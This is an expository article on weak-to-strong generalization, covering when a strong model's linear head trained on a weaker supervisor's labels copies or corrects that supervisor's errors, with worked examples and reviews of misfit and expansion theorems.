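# When a strong model linearly encodes both the truth and its weak supervisor's answers

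## Training a linear head on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model trains on labels from a less accurate source and ends up more accurate than that source. Researchers study it because developers steer today's language models largely by human judgement. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the outputs they rate highly. This method depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone checking a million lines of intricate code will make mistakes, and those mistakes will enter the training data. The model may then reproduce them, or it may use what it learned earlier to avoid them.

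### The 2023 experiments and the performance gap recovered

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made the question testable by replacing the fallible person with a small model. They trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for half of a dataset, then had it predict labels for the other half. They trained a much larger model, the student, only on those predictions. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance on the task. They then scored all three models against the correct labels on fresh examples.

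They repeated this on 22 language benchmarks recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. In nearly every setting the student beat its supervisor. To express by how much, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

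A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as well as correct ones. In an image-recognition experiment by the same team, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the test photographs. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs and 74.9% when trained on the correct labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its supervisor, a PGR of 41.5%.

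PGR is a ratio, and it can mislead when read as a measure of quality. With a smaller version of DINO, the student reached only 60.7% accuracy, yet its PGR was 57.8% because the ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. Even with a PGR of 1, the larger student would be wrong on a quarter of the photographs. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, so it can only be used in experiments where the experimenter has those labels and withholds them from the student.

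PGR also varies widely between tasks. Burns and colleagues often found a PGR above 50% for their largest students on the language benchmarks, but only about 10% on the reward-model data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, while a team of AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97. Both results came from small models. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. A high PGR for one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about another pair, which is a reason to ask what produces the gain.

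### Representations and linear heads

A neural network converts an input x into a succession of long lists of numbers, its internal activations. The representation h(x) is one such list, taken at a chosen layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, it has 4,096 coordinates at each of 32 layers. A linear head multiplies every coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

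output = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_d h_d(x)

For a yes-or-no question, a positive output means yes and a negative one means no. Training changes the weights w but not h(x). There are as many weights as entries in h(x), and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change any yes-or-no answer, so one can think of w as a direction in activation space.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats each model as a representation acquired in pretraining with a comparatively simple function on top, and attributes the strong model's strength to its better representation. Retraining only the last linear layer is a common way to adapt a pretrained network. There is also reason to expect the last layer to suit a linear head. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that, in image classifiers,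 the training loss pushes directly on the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, whereas any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

A fact about the input is linearly decodable if some fixed set of weights gives the right answer across the inputs of interest, including inputs not used to choose the weights. The last condition matters because a head with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred examples.

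A model can contain information that a linear head cannot decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear heads reached 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones, and 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The network did contain the information needed for the first task, because a stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is. But combining those two facts requires multiplication, and a linear head can only compute a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. A claim that a student "has" the truth needs the same details.

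The truth of a statement is often decodable in this sense, at least for simple facts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether such results merely reflect surface wording. A decoder given only the words, trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, scored 0.50, which is chance. Linear heads on the activations of two Llama-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for how models come to encode truth linearly. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a network that separates the two predicts the next words better.

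On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a linear head trained on correct labels averaged 72%, compared with 82% when they retrained the whole network. The linear head therefore missed some of what the strong model could do on these tasks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that, in small language models, a single direction captures less of the decodable truth as the share of facts the model cannot produce increases.

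*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, stresses that a property can be decodable even if the model never uses it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour. It matters less here because a head trained on the representation can pick up any decodable quantity, including one that is left over from earlier processing and affects nothing the model does.

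### Two answers in one representation

A representation can encode more than one decodable answer to the same question. Suppose a weak supervisor judges simple statements correctly but ignores the word "not", and h(x) has only two coordinates. The first, a(x), is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, b(x), is +1 if the supervisor would call the statement true and −1 if it would call it false.

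| Statement | Correct answer a(x) | Supervisor's answer b(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

A head with weights (1, 0) outputs the correct answer on every line. Weights that do this are called a truth direction. A head with weights (0, 1) outputs what the weak supervisor would answer, including its errors. Weights that do this are called a supervisor-simulating direction. A head with weights (½, ½) outputs the correct answer where the supervisor is right and zero where it is wrong.

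A linear head can recover either answer even if neither has its own coordinate. For example, if the network stored the sum a + b in one coordinate and the difference a − b in another, half the first plus half the second would return a(x), and half the first minus half the second would return b(x). An answer is linearly encoded if suitable weights exist, and inspecting coordinates one at a time will not settle whether they do.

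Something similar happens in real networks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear heads on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From the fourth layer on, the heads were almost perfect on such statements. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, ranking false ones above true ones. Poulis and colleagues trace the reversal to two directions. One tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains a negation. The other is right on affirmative sentences and inverted on negated ones, like the supervisor in the table. At layer 7, the second direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for roughly 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction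 accounts for more. The choice of layer can therefore determine which of the two answers a head finds more easily.

The example is limited because ignoring "not" is a very simple error. A representation that contains it may contain nothing like the errors of a particular person or small model.

### Copying and correcting

It seems odd that the student outperformed its supervisor in the 2023 experiments, because training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels even when they are wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

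The argument applies only if the student can imitate the supervisor, which depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. If 30% of the statements contain "not", the supervisor in the table is wrong on exactly those. A second supervisor might also be wrong 30% of the time, but at random. Its labels would average 0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 for a true statement and −0.4 for a false one. A head that minimizes squared error on plenty of these labels will settle on an output of 0.4 × a(x), which has the correct sign on every statement even though 30% of the labels were wrong. The first supervisor's errors do not average out, because it always gives the same statement the same wrong label, and the weights (0, 1) fit all its labels without error. More data therefore brings the student closer to the truth when the errors are random, but closer to the supervisor's answers when they are systematic.

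If none of the labelled statements contained the word "not", a(x) and b(x) would be equal on every training example, and any two weights that sum to 1 would fit the labels perfectly. The split between the truth direction and the supervisor-simulating one would then depend on whatever else shapes the weights, such as their starting values or a penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues produced both outcomes in one experiment with linear heads. They took a mid-sized model's representation of science exam questions and built weak supervisors that used only the first few coordinates, while the student's head had access to all of them. Such a student can match its supervisor exactly if its weights on the remaining coordinates are zero. The student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were correct, so it had learned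 some of their errors. It did not quite copy the supervisor completely, probably because the data were finite and training lightly penalized large weights. When they replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. They compare two situations that differ only in whether the weak supervisors' large errors lie outside what the student's head can express. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 when the large errors lie outside that range and 6 when they don't. A student can end up worse than its labels when no head expresses the truth exactly.

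The two extremes are copying, in which the trained head ends up on a direction that simulates the supervisor and repeats its mistakes, and correcting, in which the head ends up on a truth direction. Most measured students fall between them. When the supervisor is human, copying corresponds to what researchers on eliciting latent knowledge call a human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe. The representation and the training rule together determine the outcome in a given case.

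That question is easiest to ask when the representation stays fixed, because the set of functions a linear head can compute is then fixed too, and we can ask before training whether it includes the supervisor's answers. Fine-tuning the whole network changes that set. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their strong models on weak labels, the accuracy of a new linear head trained on correct labels rose from 72% to 78%, so training on the weak labels had made the truth easier to decode. Most of their experiments fine-tuned the whole model, but when they froze both models and trained only linear heads, they found similar trends and somewhat lower accuracies. From here on, the representation is frozen and only the head is trained, except in experiments described as fine-tuning the whole model.

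## Constructing a case in which the student copies every error

With the representation frozen, a student can copy its supervisor only if some linear head on h(x) reproduces the supervisor's answers. We can therefore build a failing case by hand and calculate how badly the student fails. The calculation uses two functions of the input, the correct answer t(x) and the weak supervisor's answer s(x). Both are numbers, which can represent either scores or yes (+1) and no (−1). A function's error is its average squared difference from t(x) over the inputs of interest. We also assume the supervisor has labelled so many inputs that averages over the training set match averages over all inputs, which means the results don't depend on which inputs were sampled.

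### A perfect head with a worse training loss

Suppose that a linear head can compute either answer. Some weights u give u·h(x) = t(x) on every input, and other weights v give v·h(x) = s(x). Training on the supervisor's labels picks the weights w that minimize

average of (w·h(x) − s(x))²

An average of squares cannot be negative, and w = v makes it exactly zero. Any other weights that reach zero must produce the same outputs as v, so the trained student is identical to s. Its misfit (its remaining error against the weak labels on fresh data) is zero. Its gain (the supervisor's error minus the student's error) is also zero, because the two make the same mistakes.

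The weights u would answer every question correctly, but their training loss is the average of (t(x) − s(x))², which is the supervisor's error. The worse the supervisor, the higher this loss. For the supervisor who ignores the word "not", suppose 30% of statements contain it. On those statements the correct answer and the supervisor's label differ by 2, so u has a loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while the direction that simulates the supervisor has a loss of 0.

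More labels from the same supervisor would not change this. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression in which a student model learns from a teacher model's labels, and finds that extra labelled inputs reduce the error from imperfect fitting but not the error the student inherits from the teacher.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a simple example of copying. The weak supervisor is a rule that labels a document's sentiment as positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student that sees only which words occur can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong one for "an incredible waste of time", and has no basis for classifying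 documents with neither word. When the student was instead a linear head on SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into a vector of learned features, it improved on the same rule. Unlike in the case built here, the word-based student's features may not give the true sentiment. But it can copy the rule without a sophisticated model of its supervisor, because its features include the two words the rule uses.

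### Dividing the supervisor's error

Most supervisors will be only partly copyable. For these, we can write the supervisor's error as e(x) = s(x) − t(x) and split it into an inside part, e_in, which is the best approximation to e that any linear head can compute, and an outside part, e_out, which is the remainder.

Least squares guarantees that e_out has an average product of zero with every coordinate of h(x). If the average product with some coordinate were positive, a slightly larger weight on that coordinate would bring the approximation closer to e, so it would not have been the best one. The average product of e_out with any weighted sum of coordinates is then zero too. The squares therefore add up as in Pythagoras' theorem, where ‖e‖² stands for the average of e(x)²:

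‖e‖² = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

The labels are s = t + e_in + e_out. If a linear head can compute t, then t + e_in is also the output of a linear head, and it is the closest one to the labels. So the student learns t + e_in, and

student's error = ‖e_in‖²

gain = ‖e_out‖²

The misfit is also ‖e_out‖², because e_out is the difference between the student and the labels. Charikar and colleagues extend this equality to a wider class of heads, where it becomes an inequality.

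The student copies its supervisor perfectly if and only if e_out is zero, meaning that a linear head can compute the supervisor's error e. Conversely, if one head computes the supervisor's answers s and another computes the truth t, subtracting their weights gives a head that computes e. So when the truth is linearly decodable, the student can copy the supervisor perfectly if and only if the supervisor's error is also linearly decodable. This doesn't require any part of the network to be dedicated to imitating the supervisor.

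To copy the supervisor's errors, a linear head needs more than a feature that marks where they occur. Suppose that the supervisor is right on plain statements and wrong on negated ones, and that h(x) has one coordinate for the truth of a statement, t(x), and another, n(x), that is 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 if it does not. Then n(x) marks exactly where the supervisor errs, but the error itself is e(x) = −2 × n(x) × t(x), and a linear head can't multiply coordinates, only take weighted sums of them. If true and false statements are equally common with and without "not", the best head is 0.4 × t(x), as with random errors, so all the student's answers are correct. Measured against the truth, the squared error falls from 1.2 for the supervisor to 0.36 for the student. A linear head could copy the same supervisor exactly if the network already stored the product of the two properties.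 The direction that Poulis and colleagues found in Llama, which is right on affirmative sentences and inverted on negated ones, is such a product.

### One supervisor and three representations

The supervisor's error can stay the same while the student's ranges from zero to the whole of it. Imagine a person who rates computer programs. Let t(x) be +1 if the program works and −1 if it does not, and let z(x) be +1 if a long explanation comes with it and −1 if the explanation is short. The two properties are independent, and each value is equally likely. The rater likes long explanations and gives the score

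s(x) = t(x) + 0.6 × z(x)

The rater's error is the average of (0.6z)², which is 0.36. Three students learn from these scores, each with a different representation.

| Contents of h(x) | Trained student | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 0 | 0.36 |
| t and z | t + 0.6z | 0.36 | 0 |
| t and z + ν | t + 0.3(z + ν) | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With t alone, the student cannot express the rater's preference for long explanations, so the preference averages out and the student makes no errors. With both t and z, the student reproduces the rater's scores exactly.

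In the bottom row, length is mixed with ν(x), an unrelated property of the input with mean 0 and variance 1. If the head puts weight c on this coordinate, its mean squared distance from the labels is (0.6 − c)² + c², which is smallest at c = 0.3. The student's error is then 0.3² from z plus 0.3² from ν, or 0.18. The student has half the rater's preference for long explanations, plus a sensitivity to ν that the rater lacks. If ν has variance σ², the student's error is 0.36/(1 + σ²), so the student copies less of the rater's error as σ² grows. In general, when the truth is decodable, the student inherits the fraction of the supervisor's mean squared error that a linear head can predict from h(x).

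The student with the least information does best here. Once the truth is decodable, adding coordinates to a representation cannot reduce ‖e_in‖², because a head can always give the extra coordinates zero weight. This suggests that stronger models should copy more, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though the larger students had more capacity and the team did not stop training early. The finding is consistent with the algebra, because a large model's representation is not a small model's representation with coordinates added, and it may encode a small model's mistakes less well. The team also fine-tuned whole networks on limited data, so its students may not have come close to the best fit. Its experiment with linear heads is closer to the case here. In that experiment, students improved much more on random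 errors than on errors they could reproduce, which fits the division of the error.

In the rating example the score always has the correct sign, because 0.6 is less than 1, but a working program with a long explanation ranks above an equally good one with a short explanation. When the labels are yes or no, partial copying can do more harm than the squared error suggests. Suppose the supervisor ignores "not", as before, and h(x) contains the truth and a noisy version of the supervisor's answer, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Least squares puts a weight of about 0.22 on the truth and 0.46 on the noisy answer. The supervisor is right on plain statements and wrong on negated ones, where the student usually copies the error because the noisy answer has the larger weight. The squared error falls from 1.20 to 0.74, but the student still answers about 26% of statements wrongly, compared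 with the supervisor's 30%. The student gets most negated statements right only when the variance of the noise exceeds 2.1.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The failure shown so far applies to one training rule, which only minimizes squared error. But no procedure can guarantee a good result without information beyond the inputs, the representation and the weak labels. This holds even if the procedure penalizes some weights, stops training early, trains many students and compares them, or finds both directions in the representation and chooses between them.

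We can see why by comparing two worlds in which the supervisor answers s. The truth is t in the flawed-supervisor world and s in the perfect-supervisor world. The inputs, the representation h(x) and the labels are the same in both, so a procedure that uses only these must produce the same student f in both. Realizability, the assumption that some head gives the true answer exactly, also holds in both, since linear heads can compute t and s.

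Now take yes-or-no answers. On any input where t and s differ, f must disagree with at least one of them. Averaging over all inputs gives

(share of inputs where f ≠ t) + (share where f ≠ s) ≥ (share where t ≠ s)

If t and s differ on 20% of inputs and the procedure achieves 5% error in the flawed-supervisor world, its error in the perfect-supervisor world is at least 15%, even though every label there is correct. No procedure can guarantee an error below 10% in both worlds. Random choices during training do not change this, because the inequality holds for each possible student and therefore for their average error.

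Scores obey a similar bound. For any three numbers, (f − t)² + (f − s)² is at least half of (t − s)². The rater's error was 0.36, so a student's errors in the two worlds must add up to at least 0.18. The student t + 0.3z has the smallest possible worst-case error, 0.09 in each world. It halves the rater's preference for programs with long explanations, whether that preference is a bias or a correct judgement.

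Knowing the supervisor's error rate rules out the world in which the supervisor is perfect, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose the supervisor is known to be wrong on 20% of inputs. In one world these are exactly the medical questions, and in another they are exactly the legal questions, which are equally common. If linear heads can compute the supervisor's answers and both candidate truths, the labels again fit either world. The candidate truths disagree on 40% of inputs, so the student's error rates in the two worlds sum to at least 40%. In at least one world, the student is therefore wrong on at least 20% of inputs, which is no better than its supervisor.

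Learning theory has an older form of this argument. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied learning when an adversary who knows the right answer can corrupt a share of the examples. They considered several sources of error, including an "occasionally faulty teacher". To bound the error rate that any algorithm can tolerate, they used what they call the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes different targets generate the same examples. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), an algorithm's error essentially cannot fall below the share of examples that such an adversary corrupts, whereas many efficient algorithms can overcome labels that flip at random less than half the time.

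A weak supervisor with a consistent, decodable bias can create the look-alike worlds that cause this limit, even though it is not an adversary. Most supervisors will be far from this worst case, but Lang and colleagues point out that guarantees for randomly flipped labels do not carry over to labels from another model, whose errors are not random.

A method can still work in most cases that people care about, and students did beat their supervisors in the 2023 experiments. A method that succeeds in such cases relies on something that makes the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's errors, so it will fail wherever the supervisor's answer is easier to learn. The missing information can also come from outside, since one clean label on an input where t and s differ is enough to distinguish the world with a flawed supervisor from the world with a perfect one.

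### When no head gives the exact truth

Every student above had some head that computes the truth exactly. Real representations often fall short of that, and Li and Cai give an exact formula that does not assume it. Let A be the error of the best possible head, the one that training on unlimited clean labels would produce. For least squares on a fixed representation, they prove that

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

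gain = ‖e_out‖² − A

The student's error is now larger by A, because no head can fully express the truth. The student beats its supervisor only if ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. This explains their example, in which supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. Each supervisor's average error splits into components of 4 and 1, and A is 2. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if the component of 4 falls outside what heads can express, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it falls inside.

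The supervisor's total error, ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖², doesn't determine how much comes from each term. Li and Cai show that the student's error can be anything from A to A plus the supervisor's entire error. So training on the weak labels may make things worse even when the student is strong in a natural sense, with A well below the supervisor's error. Among simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, and they leave open how often real supervisors show this pattern.

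The formula also depends on the training rule. If training shrinks the student's outputs, the formula gains an extra term, and the supervisor's mistakes can even make the student more accurate. In the simplest example, the truth is 1 and training always halves the label, so the student outputs 0.5 when trained on the correct label and 1 when the supervisor wrongly answers 2.

Li and Cai then construct their own pair of indistinguishable worlds. Let u, r and v be independent properties of the input, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's heads can use u and r but not v. The supervisor answers 2u + r + v, so training produces the student 2u + r. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v, and the best head has an error of 1 in both cases.

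| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's v component is correct. The student cannot express v, so it loses that component and does worse than its supervisor. If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor's v component has the wrong sign, and the student benefits from losing it. The student's misfit is 1 in both cases, and everything else observable without clean labels is also the same. Any procedure that guesses without clean labels whether training will help must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and any number of trial students.

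This pair of worlds addresses the objection that a perfect supervisor leaves nothing to correct. In both worlds, the supervisor makes large errors and a student trained on clean labels would easily beat it. The full example includes another supervisor, who answers −2u + r − v and has the opposite gains, so choosing which supervisor to learn from is as uncertain as deciding whether to train.

The example has to drop realizability, because under realizability the gain can be measured without a single true label. Let q(x) be the supervisor's label minus the student's output. Expanding the squares gives

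gain = misfit − 2 × average of t(x) × q(x)

Least squares makes the average product of q and any linear head zero. If t is a linear head, the last term vanishes and the gain equals the misfit, which we can compute by comparing the student with the supervisor on fresh inputs. In that case, two worlds with identical observations must have identical gains, and the gain cannot be negative. In the table above, the truth contains v, which no linear head can express, so the average of t × q is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. The gains are therefore 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3.

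You can know the gain and still not know how accurate the student is. Li and Cai check a realizable version of their example, in which the truth is ½u or −½u and the supervisor is unchanged. The gain is 1 in both cases, but the student's error is 3.25 in one and 7.25 in the other. Likewise, a least-squares student has zero misfit and zero gain both when it copies every mistake of a flawed supervisor and when its supervisor is perfect.

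The misfit can be informative even when realizability does not hold exactly. Their bounds imply that the gain lies within 2 × √(A × misfit) of the misfit, where A is the error of the best head. In the example, A and the misfit are both 1, so the gain can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the two worlds reach those limits. The gain must be positive once the misfit exceeds 4A. If the best head has an error of 0.02, a misfit above 0.08 is enough. But A can't be determined from unlabelled data and weak labels, because it depends on the true answers.

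## Which assumptions in the proofs exclude the failure

Several published theorems guarantee that a student trained on weak labels will beat its supervisor, or limit how much of the supervisor's error it can inherit. In the failing case above, linear heads can compute both the truth t(x) and the supervisor's answer s(x), and training settles on s(x). For each theorem, this case must either violate an assumption or make the guaranteed gain zero. Verifying the assumptions rules out copying the supervisor if copying violates one of them, but gives no protection if the guaranteed gain is zero.

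### Misfit bounds

The theorem of Charikar and colleagues relates the student's error to its misfit:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The set of heads must be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two heads in the set is also in the set. Linear heads satisfy this because averaging their weights averages their outputs. Training must find the head in the set whose outputs have the smallest average squared distance from the supervisor's answers over all inputs. Some head in the set must also compute the truth, an assumption called realizability. The supervisor's labels can come from any function.

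The proof treats training as a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. The point is s, and the plane is the set of functions that the heads can compute. Let f be the trained student, and consider a small step from f towards t. For any fraction τ between 0 and 1, the function f + τ(t − f) is a weighted average of f and t, so some head computes it. Since f is already the closest function to s, the step cannot bring it closer:

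average of (f + τ(t − f) − s)² ≥ average of (f − s)²

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by τ gives

2 × average of (t − f)(f − s) + τ × average of (t − f)² ≥ 0

As τ shrinks to zero, so does the last term, and the average of (t − f)(f − s) therefore cannot be negative. Now write t − s as (t − f) + (f − s) and square it:

supervisor's error = student's error + misfit + 2 × average of (t − f)(f − s)

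The final term is never negative, so dropping it gives the theorem. With linear heads, one can step away from t as well as towards it, so the final term is zero and the inequality becomes the earlier equality.

The failing case satisfies every assumption. The proof allows s to lie inside the set of functions the heads can compute, and when it does, the perpendicular from s to that set has length zero. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor.

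The misfit indicates a gain only if realizability holds, at least roughly. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles of two models in synthetic regressions. When the student had the better representation, its gain was almost exactly the misfit. When the supervisor had the better representation, the student instead lost accuracy by the amount of the misfit. The same reversal occurred without a deliberate swap when they pretrained both networks on little data, because the 8-layer network then learned a worse representation than the 2-layer one. A large misfit is therefore evidence of a gain only if there is another reason to think the student's representation is better.

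The theorem also has a version for finite data and imperfect heads. If the best head has error ε and the student sees n weak labels, the bound loosens by terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the second term takes sixteen times as many labels. These corrections matter on real data. In one experiment, eight small models each supervised MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecules, in predicting how readily compounds dissolve in fat. The exact theorem would put each student's error below its supervisor's error minus the misfit, but all eight students' errors exceeded that figure, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The figure was still useful for choosing a supervisor, because the supervisor with the lowest figure produced the best student. But calculating it requires true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

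### Other losses and non-convex students

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the projection argument to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function ψ. The divergence between p and q is the height of ψ at p above the tangent line drawn at q:

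D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ψ′(q)(p − q)

With ψ(p) = p², this is the squared distance (p − q)². Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. The resulting theorem has the same form. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus a misfit, which is now a KL divergence.

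The theorem requires two changes to ordinary training. First, the student's probability has to come first in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, whereas standard training puts the supervisor's first. Second, the set of classifiers the student can learn has to be convex, so it must contain the average of any two of its members. A classifier usually passes the output of a linear head through an S-shaped function to get a probability, and the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student learn a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term proportional to 1/√k. They used k = 100 in most experiments.

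Neither change prevents copying. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that if the supervisor belongs to the student's class, the trained student will be the supervisor and the misfit will be zero. The same is true of any loss that is minimized when the student's outputs match the labels. The new theorem also covers only cross-entropy, so it does not guarantee that the student will give more correct answers.

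Their experiments again show that realizability matters. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger models from the same family as students, larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, while under the theorem it should be no larger, apart from the error term. One significant reason was that even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss, so no available head computed the truth. When the researchers scored everything against the best student's predictions instead of the true answers, the gain followed the misfit more closely. That check also needs correct labels, to train the best student.

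Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realizability. They treat the supervisor and the student as random, since different training data would have produced different models, and they average errors over these possibilities. For squared loss they prove

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 × √(student's error) × √D

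Here D is the average squared distance between the student and what they call its posterior mean teacher. This teacher's answers are the average of the answers from every supervisor that could have led to this student, with more weight given to the likelier supervisors. If the student's answers equal that average, D is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly meets this ideal condition. Every supervisor that could have produced the student gives the same answers as the student, so their average does too, and D is zero. But the misfit is also zero, so the theorem holds in the failing case and guarantees no gain.

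Xu and colleagues also show that, in their framework, the misfit equals D plus the variance among the supervisors that could have led to the student. The student improves on its supervisor by averaging out the differences among those supervisors, and it keeps any error they share. If every possible supervisor answers t + b plus its own random part, where b is a common bias, a student that removes the random parts completely will still answer t + b.

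The regression example is of this kind. The supervisor is a random linear function of d inputs, the student is much wider than the supervisor, and the number of weak labels is a fraction γ of d. The guaranteed gain approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the answers across possible supervisors. If B is 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9, and it disappears as γ approaches 1. The student gains because it has too few labels to predict its supervisor's answers.

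Training several supervisors on separate data and comparing their answers shows how much of their behaviour is random. Xu and colleagues did this with language models and found that averaging the supervisors' labels lowered the student's loss, mainly by reducing variance. Once the supervisors are trained, the comparison needs no more true labels, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

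### Expansion and robustness

The misfit theorems place no restriction on the supervisor's mistakes. Lang and colleagues restrict how the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong relate to those it gets right. Their theory gives every input a set of neighbours. For text, a sentence's neighbours could be its fluent paraphrases, which normally have the same correct answer.

A classifier is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues also prove their results for classifiers that give most neighbours the same answer as the input, which is a more realistic requirement.

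Expansion is a property of the data and the supervisor together. Among labelled inputs that share a correct answer, the good inputs are those the supervisor labels correctly, and the bad inputs are those it labels incorrectly. The condition applies to groups of inputs that some available head classifies correctly and robustly. Expansion holds with constants c and q if every such group that contains a share p of the good inputs, with p greater than q, has neighbours among at least a share c × p of the bad inputs. With c = 0.8 and q below 0.5, a group containing half of the good inputs must have neighbours among at least 40% of the bad inputs.

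Let α be the share of bad inputs, m the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and ρ the share on which the student is not robust. The correction bound is

student's error ≤ m + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

It applies when α is below one half, q is small enough, and m and ρ are not too large. Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most m + α. Expansion can lower that bound by up to 1.5α. For example, if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs and c is 0.9, a student that disagrees with 15% of the labels and is not robust on 2% of inputs has an error of at most 9.3%.

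These assumptions rule out perfect copying. Suppose that a student reproduces every label and is robust on more than a share q of the good inputs. By expansion, some of those good inputs have bad neighbours. Because the student is robust on those inputs, it gives their bad neighbours the same answer, which is correct. But the supervisor's labels for bad inputs are wrong, so the student cannot have reproduced every label. A student that copies perfectly can therefore be robust on at most a share q of the good inputs.

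For example, the word-counting student described earlier, which learned from a rule about "incredible" and "horrible", fits every weak label, so m is zero. But it is extremely fragile: changing "an incredible film" to "a superb film" drops its score from a large positive number to zero. The bound does not cover this student because ρ is far too high.

Lang and colleagues tested the same rule on film reviews, this time with a linear head on SentenceBERT. They measured expansion separately for negative and positive reviews and reported the worst of five training runs.

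| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

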